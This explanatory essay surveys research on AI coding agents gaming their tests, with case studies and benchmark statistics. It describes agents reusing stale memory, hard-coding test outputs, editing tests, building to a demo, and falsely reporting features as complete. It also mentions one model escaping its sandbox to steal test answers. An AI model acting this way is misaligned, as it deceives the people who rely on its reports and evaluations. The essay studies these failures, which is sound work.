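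Sakana AI knew that its AI CUDA Engineer could cheat, as it had already thrown out some early results because kernels were reusing the output of an earlier PyTorch run, according to Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Outsiders then failed to confirm the published speedups, and Sakana apologized within four days. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

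Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark that Sakana used, lists a trick that may be similar:

1. The checker runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the right answer in the processor's memory.
2. The checker releases that memory without erasing it.
3. The new kernel requests memory for its own output and receives the same block.
4. The kernel does nothing. The checker reads the block, finds the old answer there and accepts it.

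Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an updated system on 200 of the benchmark's tasks for a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, and got an average speedup of 3.13. When they removed the tasks they considered flawed, more than 80 of the 200, the average fell to 1.49. Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged which tasks had wasteful baselines, so the 1.49 figure depends partly on an AI model's opinion.

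The largest fake speedup they describe is 123.6. The task was a long calculation that ended with a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + … + e^xₙ)

The task mistakenly applied softmax to lists with only one number. The result is then e^x / e^x = 1, whatever x is, so the final answer is the same constant for every input. The winning kernel writes that constant. Its source code still contains the nested loops for the full calculation, but nothing uses their result, so a compiler can delete them, which probably explains the speed. Someone skimming the source could easily take it for a real implementation. In an ordinary mean over 200 tasks, this kernel alone would add about 0.6 to the average speedup.

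The kernel gives the right answer to the task as written, so it would pass any hidden test of the same task. The fault was in the task, which was supposed to measure how well the system could speed up useful calculations.

A 51-fold speedup on another task is even harder to call cheating. The task was to multiply a diagonal matrix, which is zero off its main diagonal, by an ordinary one. The PyTorch version treated the diagonal matrix like any other, which takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. The new kernel multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes n². Any competent programmer would make that change, and the result is useful, but the speedup mostly reflects the original's inefficiency.

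### The store that did not store

The very fast data store in Ion Stoica's 2026 keynote came from Jitskit, a Berkeley project in which AI agents write a whole key-value store for one use. The two basic operations of a key-value store are `put(k, v)`, which saves the value v under the key k, and `get(k)`, which returns the last value saved there. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) chose key-value stores partly because the rule for `get` is so simple to check that they expected little room for fake improvements.

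An agent's program had gone about 12 rounds without progress when its throughput suddenly rose about sixfold. A reviewer surprised by the gain read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The benchmark, YCSB, computes each value from its key and a small seed. The program kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value on each read. Every answer matched what the benchmark had saved, so the correctness checks passed.

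The project's usual YCSB set-up has 250 million values of 100 bytes each, which take up 25 gigabytes. Storing a seed for each value instead takes 4 gigabytes. With a memory limit of 8 gigabytes, the seeds all fit in memory, but a store that keeps the actual values has to fetch many of them from disk.

Hidden tests would not have helped if they had used the same generator, because the program could have recomputed those values too. Liu and colleagues recommend values that contain fresh randomness hidden from the agent. A 16-byte seed can represent at most 2¹²⁸ different values, but there are 2⁸⁰⁰ possible 100-byte values. If the benchmark picks among them unpredictably, a program has practically no chance of returning the right bytes unless it has stored them.

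Stoica explained the episode with two gaps. His "requirement gap" is the difference between what people want and what they have told the agent, so it is another name for the specification gap. The "model gap" is the difference between the developers' model of the world and the world itself, and it includes false environment assumptions such as the one at Thule. Krentsel and colleagues find both in the key-value store. Nobody had specified that the store must preserve whatever values its users supply, and the benchmark's values were predictable in a way that real ones aren't. Closing both gaps would take two separate fixes, adding the missing requirement and making the test data realistic.

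The first half of that diagnosis is debatable. The sample specification that Liu and colleagues print says that a read must return the last value written. If the agent had that line, the written requirement was fine, and the program violated it on every value that YCSB would not have generated. The tests missed this bug.

Whether a shortcut is gaming or good engineering can depend on the specification, as another of the project's programs shows. On a record of real traffic from Meta, the agent used each key itself as its position in memory instead of finding the position by the usual method. This was very fast because the keys in that record were closely packed whole numbers. With text keys or widely scattered numbers, the program would have returned wrong results without any warning. Liu and colleagues suggest shuffling the keys in the test to rule this out. But if real users will always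 have closely packed keys, they say, the developers should write that into the specification, which would make the same code a legitimate optimization.

The model gap can also extend to the computer that runs the tests. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026 an OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that its developers believed was sealed off. The model used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. GenProg's candidate, by contrast, had interfered with its own scoring by accident when it deleted the target files.

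### Would a better specification have prevented this?

In the keynote, Stoica asked the audience whether they would think to specify that a key-value store must store values. The conference notes on Metadata, written by someone who works on formal methods, reply, "Yes, I totally would." They add that such statements would be among the first things to write down, because specifying means stating what seems too obvious to mention. On this view, the Berkeley group made an ordinary specification error and drew too grand a lesson from it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought of the requirement.

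The objection is right about several of these cases. A standard specification of sorting requires the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. The second requirement rules out programs that return an empty list, along with all others that lose, invent or duplicate items. The person writing the specification doesn't have to foresee any of these programs. This is a much better approach than adding a new prohibition after each surprise, as Krcah did with the jumping creatures.

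But that specification covers only the relation between input and output. A program could meet it and also delete the files used for scoring. A program that sleeps forever would meet it too, because it never returns a wrong list, so the author would also need to require an answer and set a time limit. One Jitskit specification set a memory limit of 8 gigabytes, and the agent wrote a store that used all 8 while idle and ran out of memory within 30 seconds of starting work. The specification's author had assumed that any reasonable design would leave some memory free.

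Stoica's answer to the general objection is that "Intentions are always broader than the prompt." Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons why nobody can certify that a specification has captured everything:

- People can often recognize bad behaviour when they see it but can't state the rule it breaks.
- They discover some of their wishes only by using the program. A shop may not realize that it wants a person to approve large refunds until an agent pays out its first four-figure one.
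- Nobody can examine every situation the program will meet.

Small, closed problems can sometimes be specified completely. An 8-bit adder, for example, has only 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and one line of arithmetic gives the right output for each. That specification is complete as long as people care only about the sums. If they also care about the adder's speed or power use, they have to specify those too.

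The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Someone trained in formal methods would have caught the empty list and the store that kept no values, and agents make that training more valuable because they find careless omissions so quickly. The training helps less when the customer hasn't yet decided what the program should do. Krentsel and colleagues ask, for example, whether files that a user has deleted should stay deleted after someone restores an old backup. A specification can record either answer, but its author first has to think of the question and then ask someone with the authority to decide.

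## How often do coding agents build to the tests instead of the task?

A reviewer discovered that the Berkeley store kept no values by looking into a surprising speedup. Counting such programs takes a more systematic search, usually with some tests withheld from the agent. Coding agents now pass nearly all the tests they can run and often fail many of the withheld ones, though ordinary mistakes account for much of the difference. Researchers who checked the work of several 2025 models on ordinary, clearly stated tasks found blatant cheating in at most about 2 percent of attempts. On tasks that offer an easy shortcut, or that can't be passed without cheating, some models have cheated more than half the time.

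### SpecBench

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks. The researchers' reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a simple data format, to about 110,000 lines for the core of an operating system.

For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. The held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. The specification warns that users will combine features like this. The reference program passes both sets of tests, so the task is possible.

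The gap for a program c is

Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val is the share of visible tests that c passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. One agent's database passed every visible test and 35 percent of the held-out ones, so its gap was 1 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65 points. Sion and April's evaluation gap compares the same two kinds of test, but uses the probability of passing them.

The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that can run many models. Each wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised the program over many rounds, while a separate search program selected which version to develop further. In about 2,000 runs, scores on the visible tests were usually close to 100 percent. Claude Code's scores on the held-out tests were 43 to 48 points lower under each of three search methods.

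Larger tasks had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. It rises by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (28 in their abstract), or about 8 points for each doubling. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The worst gap they report is 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. A 100-point gap means passing every visible test and no held-out ones.

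Stronger models, as measured by MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), had smaller gaps. Visible scores barely differed between models, so a team that switched to a cheaper model and watched only its visible tests might not notice a loss of quality. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings they widened it.

The most blatant example in the study came from Codex, which was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through the gcc compiler and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. When the resulting program is given code to compile, it computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the text and looks it up in the table. If there is a match, it produces machine code that prints the saved output. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had already produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines,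 which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The search kept the table because it ranked programs by their scores on the visible tests.

### What else can produce a gap

Zhao and colleagues treat the gap as a measure of reward hacking, but when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare. Far more often, an agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. In the database with the 65-point gap, the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns from a join, which the researchers say wasn't deliberate.

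A gap can appear even if the builder never sees a test. Suppose each feature of a program works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. A test of one feature passes 95 percent of the time, a test that combines three passes 86 percent (0.95³), and a test that combines five passes 77 percent. Ordinary bugs alone would therefore produce a gap of 9 or 18 points. Large programs have more features to combine, so this could also explain part of why the gap grows with program size, but it can't plausibly explain a gap of 97 points.

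SpecBench includes a real example, a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision using a different collection of tests. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's 46 visible compiler tests but only 83.3 percent of the 299 held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the extra failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The tests its developers had used contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it is hard to distinguish from ordinary bugs in an area that nobody had tested.

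Held-out tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench, a widely used collection of tasks based on real bug reports from open-source projects, checks an agent's fix with tests from the developers' original fix. Those tests may require details that the task never mentions. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models look for such tests, and the models flagged 23 percent of the tasks in one version of the benchmark and 35 percent in another. When the researchers relaxed the tests, 61 percent of 2,186 rejected fixes on flagged tasks passed. SpecBench's reference programs don't rule out this problem, because they show only that some program can pass the tests, not that every correct program would.

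Giving the agent better tests can help separate these explanations. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set and left the held-out set unchanged. On the SQL database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agent could combine the features but hadn't been steered towards doing so. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth about 9 points. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. In those cases, the agent may have been unable to do the work.

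Another approach measures the gap before the agent has seen any of the tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) had one system write fixes for 449 tasks and another write tests for them. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 of the fixes passed the generated tests, but 50 of these (21.8 percent) failed the benchmark's held-out tests. The model had not seen the generated tests when it wrote these fixes, so this share reflects errors in the fixes or weaknesses in the tests. The researchers then let the model revise the remaining 220 fixes, or their tests, to make the two agree. Another 22 fixes passed, but 14 of them failed the held-out tests, which raised the overall share to 25.5 percent.

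Most of the false passes were therefore there from the start. The rate of 14 out of 22 is much higher than 50 out of 229, but the 22 came from tasks where the first attempt had failed. Those tasks were probably harder, so the difference can't all be attributed to fitting the tests.

### Agents that write their own tests

Agents also write tests for themselves, and developers may find it reassuring when these pass. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how far these tests can be trusted in *FEATUREARC*. The researchers, most of them at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave ten agents 73 tasks taken from the histories of real projects. In each task, the agent builds one feature in 2 to 10 stages. It receives one specification at a time, extends its own earlier code, and never learns how it did on the hidden tests.

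The agents included recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Overall, they passed 62.7 percent of first stages but completed only 28.5 percent of whole features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6 percent of first stages and completing 49.3 percent of features. After failing a stage, agents continued without noticing the error about 95 percent of the time.

In 73.8 percent of all stages, the agent's last test run passed. These are the shares of stages that then passed the hidden tests of new behaviour:

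| | All ten agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own tests passed | 52.7% | 68.6% | 54.5% |
| The agent's own tests failed | 45.2% | 68.1% | 46.4% |

For Claude Opus 5.5, the result of its own tests made almost no difference to how often it passed the hidden tests. Across all agents, 50.4 percent of stages passed the hidden tests, or odds of about 1.02 to 1. When an agent's own tests passed, those odds rose to 1.11 to 1, a factor of only about 1.1. The factor for the hidden tests was 20 in the earlier example of 1,000 candidate programs.

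Failing tests didn't help much either, because agents usually dismissed them. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed beforehand. It had run the same test on the starting code to check this in only 23 of those 321 stages.

These agents received no information about the hidden tests, so they couldn't have fitted their code to them. Wang and colleagues examined 239 stages in which the agent's own tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The most common reason, in 54 percent of cases, was wrong logic or a misread specification. If an agent misreads a requirement, it can put the same misreading into both the program and the test, and the test will then pass.

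The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 of these stages, 34 had a first failed check that tested something the specifications stated outright. In another 12, what the check tested followed from the specifications, and in the remaining 14 it followed from the code the agent had started with.

### A library that nothing used

Held-out tests can miss gaming as well as exaggerate it. In *Building to the Test*, a Microsoft study, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked an agent to rebuild a data table for web pages, moving it from the React framework to another, Angular. The task called for a library of parts that other developers could use in their own programs.

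The researchers' 222 tests operate the table in a web browser much as a user would. A library displays nothing by itself, so the tests need a demo, a small web page that shows the table. In a proper delivery, the demo calls the library, and the library's code runs the table.

The researchers ran GitHub's Copilot agent 18 times, across two models and three conditions. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them and see which passed but couldn't read their code, and its instructions described them as "a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped that warning and some other guidance. The researchers then checked whether the library actually supported four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table with the keyboard.

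| Model | Condition | Tests passed out of 222, by run | Functions missing from the library or unused, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests and warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Tests, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Tests and warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
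| GPT-5.5 | Tests, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

In 7 of the 12 runs with tests available, the agent wrote at least one of the functions directly into the demo. Of the 20 instances of this, 12 involved a function that the library also contained code for, but the demo never called that code. In the other 8, the library had no working version of the function. The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 was the only one in which the agent never ran the tests it was offered.

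To confirm that the code was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced it with a no-op, an instruction that does nothing, and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests passed both with and without the library's resizing code. The same change to a Claude library that the demo did use made 12 of the 29 tests fail. Disabling any of the 12 unused pieces of code left the score unchanged.

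The agents gave no hint of the problem in their final messages. One GPT-5.5 agent reported that it had delivered "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing", but it had written a single 1,758-line file with no library. Another said its component library was complete, although three of the four functions existed only in the demo.

SpecBench's formula would probably show little or no gap here. The demo does sort, select and resize, so more tests of the same kind would mostly pass. But the code is in the wrong place, which a developer would discover when trying to use the library in another program.

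It is less clear whether the agents took a shortcut or failed to understand what a library is for. Ma and colleagues find some support for both explanations. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which sounds deliberate. But the mistaken final messages suggest that agents may not have seen the difference between what they were asked for and what they built. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a working library with a perfect score in four runs, so it could do the task. GPT-5.5 never produced a library that was both genuine and complete, so it may have been unable to. The study shows that the problem can happen, but with only one task and three runs per condition, the researchers leave open how common it is.

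### Tests that no honest program can pass

If an honest program is certain to fail the tests, an agent's inability to write one can't explain why its program passes. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from existing benchmarks and changes the tests to contradict the written description. If the task is to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, for instance, a changed test might require the function to classify 7 as not prime. The main instructions tell the agent to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong, so an agent whose program passes has broken the instructions.

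OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the impossible SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong, and 54 percent of those in which the tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected result, it passed 2.9 percent, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of task.

The simplest method was to edit the tests. Some agents wrote code that recognized a particular test and returned the expected answer, and others counted calls to a function so that it could return different results for the same input. GPT-5 once created a type of value that counts as equal to any text, which satisfied two tests that required different text.

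Even these results leave some doubt about motive. In one case Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a correct fix, reversed it after a test failed, and justified the change as "backward compatibility". Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, separate cheating from failure using a task that can be done honestly. A model must combine given numbers with ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. Given 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 13, it could answer 3 × 5 − 2. The model can also edit the problem file and the test file. The researchers check the arithmetic against the original problem, so if a wrong answer passes, the model must have changed one of the files. They warn that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking".

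### Rates on ordinary tasks

Impossible tasks show what a model does when honest work can't succeed, but they are weak evidence of how often it cheats in normal use. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of agents working on 498 ordinary SWE-bench tasks for fixes that passed the tests but clearly wouldn't solve the real problem. It found 5 by OpenAI's o4-mini, or 1 percent, and none by four other models, including GPT-5. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 498 tasks puts the upper bound on a model's rate at about 0.6 percent. That bound assumes that the tasks resemble normal use and that the search missed nothing, though CAISI acknowledges that its search tool may have missed some cases.

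*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) made cheating easy by putting the test file in the agent's own folder. It tested three commercial agents, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, on 154 hard programming puzzles. On the 145 puzzles with clear specifications, the agents stored test answers or tampered with the tests in 0.7 to 2.1 percent of cases. For 20.7 percent of the puzzles, Claude Code, then running Claude Sonnet 4, also submitted partial solutions, such as a program that solves small cases properly and returns 0 for every large one. Whether these count as gaming is debatable, since a person who couldn't solve the puzzle might submit the same thing as a best effort.

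The other nine puzzles had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers, which made them much like the tasks in ImpossibleBench. Codex stored test answers in four of the nine, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two.

Gabor and colleagues also examined why programs passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Their percentages imply nine such programs among the clear puzzles. Four were honest attempts that missed something, three were partial solutions and two were cheats. Three more partial solutions also passed the held-out tests. This sample is very small, but it supports the view that a gap between visible and held-out results is, on its own, weak evidence of any particular cause.

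Rates are much higher when researchers plant a shortcut. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents build machine-learning models, and each task contains an optional shortcut to a good score. AI judges classified the final submission as reward hacking in 57 percent of their verdicts, ranging from 21 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports measurements on newer models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested on the same system. The software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a version of SWE-bench, and the reviewing model judged that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix. Copied fixes generally work, so copying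 misleads people more about the model's ability than about the program. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) used unpublished tasks and found that attempts to obtain the answer instead of deriving it were concentrated on the hardest tasks. No run by Claude Opus 4.8 was judged to be hacking.

The figure closest to a rate in everyday use comes from Transluce, a research organization that examined records of real coding sessions. According to Rogero, nearly 2 percent of sessions contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success or weakening the checks on its work. That covers more than gaming tests, but it is the same order of magnitude as the rates on ordinary benchmark tasks.

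### What raises or lowers the rate

Training has the clearest effect on how often models game their tasks. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful answers. The trained model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 43 percent in settings without programming and 301 percent, to about four times the earlier rate, in settings with it. Letting models reason for longer also raised the rate, but only slightly and not in every setting.

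A few examples of cheating in the training data can be enough to teach a model to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues trained small models on about 15,600 solutions by o4-mini, selected because they had passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, one model that had previously solved the task honestly cheated in 96 percent of cases. Removing the cheating examples before training kept the rate near zero. Another model of similar size hardly cheated at all after the same training.

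Agents also cheat more after they have failed. In one part of ImpossibleBench, repeated attempts with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 percent. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for a cause inside the models, using everyday stories to find a pattern of internal activity that goes with a task turning out badly. On hard or impossible coding tasks, this pattern grew stronger over the turns before a model cheated. Weakening it moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it further made the model misread failing tests as passing. In another model, the pattern was the same whether the model cheated or failed without cheating, so this may not be a general explanation.

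Instructions have had very uneven effects. On ImpossibleBench's puzzles with contradictory tests, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. The loosest wording asked for a program that follows the description and passes all the tests, which is impossible, so the high rate is partly due to the request. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 percent. In *BAITBENCH*, a request for valid work lowered the rate by about 6 points. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80 percent.

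Letting agents stop and ask for a person worked better for some models. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write code that recognized a test.

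Studies disagree about whether stronger models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found on ImpossibleBench that they generally do, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models on SpecBench. Differences in benchmark design may explain much of this disagreement. SpecBench's gap includes honest failures to combine features, which are more common in weak models. ImpossibleBench counts a cheat only if the whole set of tests passes, so it leaves out any weak model that tries to cheat and fails.

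## Is AI-written code less reliable than code written by people?

Coding agents often fail tests they haven't seen, but people write faulty programs too. A fair comparison needs an AI-written program and a human-written one that do the same job, and a test that applies equally to both. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) made such a comparison in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* and found that the AI-written programs crashed and hung much less often. But some of those programs still lacked important features late in development, when nearly all their tests were passing. AI-written code scores low on security benchmarks, but most of these benchmarks don't measure how people would have done.

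### Ten utilities rebuilt from their manuals

Miller also ran the original fuzzing experiments on Unix utilities in the 1980s. This time, he and his colleagues had Claude Code, running the model Opus 4.8, write new versions of ten Linux utilities in C. They ranged from 412 lines for `tac`, which prints a file's lines in reverse order, to 19,582 lines for `less`, which shows text one screen at a time.

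The agents worked from the manuals. They could not read the source code of the existing programs or run them, although they could use public test suites. If a manual was ambiguous, a person could try the input on the original program and tell the agents which behaviour to follow. The work had five stages:

1. Agents turn the manual into a checklist of features and write tests for each one.
2. They design the program and list gaps in the manual for a person to settle. A critic agent reviews the design until it has no more objections.
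3. They write the code one checklist item at a time, running the tests and fixing what fails.
4. A separate agent compares the program with the manual and sends it back if anything is missing or wrong.
5. Another agent looks for security defects, using standard tools such as sanitizers. The program goes back for repairs until an audit finds nothing serious, or until it has had 20 audits.

The researchers didn't let the agents use fuzzing, so the agents couldn't prepare for the final test. The researchers then fuzzed both versions of each utility with about 12 gigabytes of random input and with AFL++, a coverage-guided fuzzer. AFL++ couldn't run `less`, which needs a terminal. They traced every failure to its cause and counted each bug once per version.

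### Nineteen failures against five

Fuzzing found 19 failures in the human-written versions and 5 in the AI-written ones. The descriptions that Shafique and colleagues give of each failure make it possible to sort them by where the fault lay:

| Location of the fault | Human-written versions | AI-written versions |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own code | 12 | 1 |
| A library that the program uses | 6 | 3 |
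| Enormous calculations in `dc`, a calculator | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

Many of the human errors were old mistakes in C. In `tnftp`, a file-transfer program, users can write a macro that refers to its arguments by number. A large enough number overflows and becomes negative, as the midpoint did in binary search. The program checks only that the number isn't too high, so it reads memory outside the list of arguments and crashes. The human-written `make`, which runs the commands needed to build other software, crashed on a definition that referred to itself indirectly. It kept expanding the definition until it ran out of memory for nested calls, while the AI-written version limited nesting and reported an error.

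The one failure in the agents' own code was in `ptx`, which makes an index showing each word in context. Their version rescans the surrounding text for every word. On a file with no line breaks, the surrounding text is the whole file, so doubling the file's length roughly quadruples the work. A 2.6-megabyte file took more than ten minutes. The agents had explicit instructions to avoid needlessly slow algorithms.

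The AI-written code had fewer hangs than the human-written code (3 compared with 4) and far fewer crashes (2 compared with 15). Shafique and colleagues describe the AI-written code as more likely to hang, but that is true only as a share of its failures, 3 out of 5 compared with 4 out of 19 for the human-written code.

Rewriting a program doesn't remove bugs from the libraries it still uses. Both versions of `grep`, which searches text for a pattern, rely on GNU's pattern-matching library. In a pattern, `+` means "one or more of the preceding item". The library copies its internal representation of the item for each `+`, so every extra `+` in a row can double the memory needed, and 27 of them can take more than 100 gigabytes. The same library crashed both versions of `ptx`. A bug in libedit, a command-line editing library, crashed both versions of `tnftp`. Miller had reported that bug in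 2022.

Some AI-written versions avoided a crash by doing less. The human-written `tnftp` adopts the user's character encoding, which exposes another bug in libedit. The AI-written one never does this, so it doesn't crash, but it silently discards accented letters and other non-ASCII characters typed at its prompt. The human-written `dash`, a command shell, crashed on an odd construction that the AI-written shell rejects as a syntax error.

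The size of the advantage is also uncertain because there were only ten programs, and `tnftp` alone accounts for 7 of the 19 human failures. Without it, there would be 12 failures in the human-written versions and 4 in the AI-written ones. Still, the human-written versions were a demanding standard because they were current releases of widely used software.

### A `make` that could build almost nothing

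The fuzzing counted only crashes and hangs. Shafique and colleagues give no comparable count of wrong answers or missing features, and their account of the development work shows why that matters.

The agents' version of `make` passed all the tests the agents had written and had been through more than 20 audits against the manual, but it could still build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers found this by building real software with it, including the Linux kernel in three configurations and 17 other packages, such as the databases PostgreSQL and SQLite. These builds exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

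In `less`, eleven command-line options did nothing. The program recognized each option and stored the user's choice, but no other code used it. The problem survived four rounds of audits, and 1,217 of the program's 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option. Such a test for a line-numbering option would pass if `less` ran without an error message, even if no line numbers appeared. The design for `less` had identified a scrolling mechanism that several options needed, but the agents never built it.

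Agents also reported features as complete when they had written only a placeholder. Sometimes they skipped a feature and said it had been waived, although nobody had approved this. Four audits, the agents' own tests and the public test suite all failed to catch a missing option in `grep`. One audit also wrongly reported that `grep` should reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, and an agent changed the program accordingly. The next audit found that, according to the manual, a negative limit means no limit, and the change was reversed.

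Agents derived the tests for `make` from the same manual as the program, and the audits used the same checklist and tests, which weakened both the tests and the audits. PostgreSQL's build files came from people who had never seen that checklist and needed `make` to work. Shafique and colleagues conclude that the difficulty with large programs was verifying the code, not generating it.

A program can therefore be robust, meaning that bad input doesn't crash it, without being correct or complete. The 19-to-5 result is good evidence that agents can write robust C programs under close supervision, but it doesn't show that the programs are as correct or complete as the originals.

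### How often is AI-written code secure?

Shafique and colleagues describe two early studies that found security problems in code written with AI. Pearce and colleagues found in 2022 that about 40 percent of the code GitHub Copilot suggested in their tests was vulnerable. Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the tools only completed lines or answered questions, and couldn't run code and revise it as agents do.

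*SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) tested agents on 105 tasks from open-source C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent started from the project as it was just before a person introduced a memory-safety vulnerability, and was asked to do the same job that person had done. The best agent, SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a solution that was both correct and secure 23.8 percent of the time.

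The 76 percent includes both solutions that didn't work and solutions that counted as insecure. In 53.3 percent of cases, the solution was functionally incorrect, whatever its security. The other 22.9 percent worked but either contained the original vulnerability or set off a warning from an automated scanner. Roughly half of the working solutions therefore counted as secure. When Chen and colleagues checked a sample of such scanner warnings by hand, about half were false alarms.

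Newer models write working code far more often, but it still contains many vulnerabilities. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed code from 150 projects with known vulnerabilities and asked agents to rewrite it from specifications that never mentioned security. They removed three different amounts from each project, creating 450 tasks in seven languages. Claude Fable 5's code worked in 91.1 percent of the tasks, but was both working and secure in only 25.1 percent. The other five models produced working and secure code in 16.4 to 24.7 percent of the tasks.

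One task involves a service that runs the system command `mount` with a path supplied by a user. A program can build the command as text and give it to a shell. If the user's path is `/data; echo hello`, the shell ends the first command at the semicolon and then runs `echo hello`. An attacker could put a harmful command there instead. The safe method passes the path as a separate argument that no shell interprets. Four of the six models used the safe method, but all six programs passed the functional tests.

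None of the six models succeeded on a task from LocalAI, a program that runs AI models on a server. The server fetches whatever is at an address the user supplies. If the address starts with `file://`, the server reads its own disk, so a user can request a file such as `/etc/passwd`, which lists the system's accounts. The repaired version allows only files inside one folder, but the specification didn't include this restriction and no model added it.

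This is a specification gap, and Wu and colleagues found that such gaps account for many of the worst results. On memory safety, where the defence is often a simple check beside the code it protects, 34.3 percent of attempts were working and secure, compared with 0.7 percent on information exposure, where the program has to withhold data that the specification doesn't mark as private.

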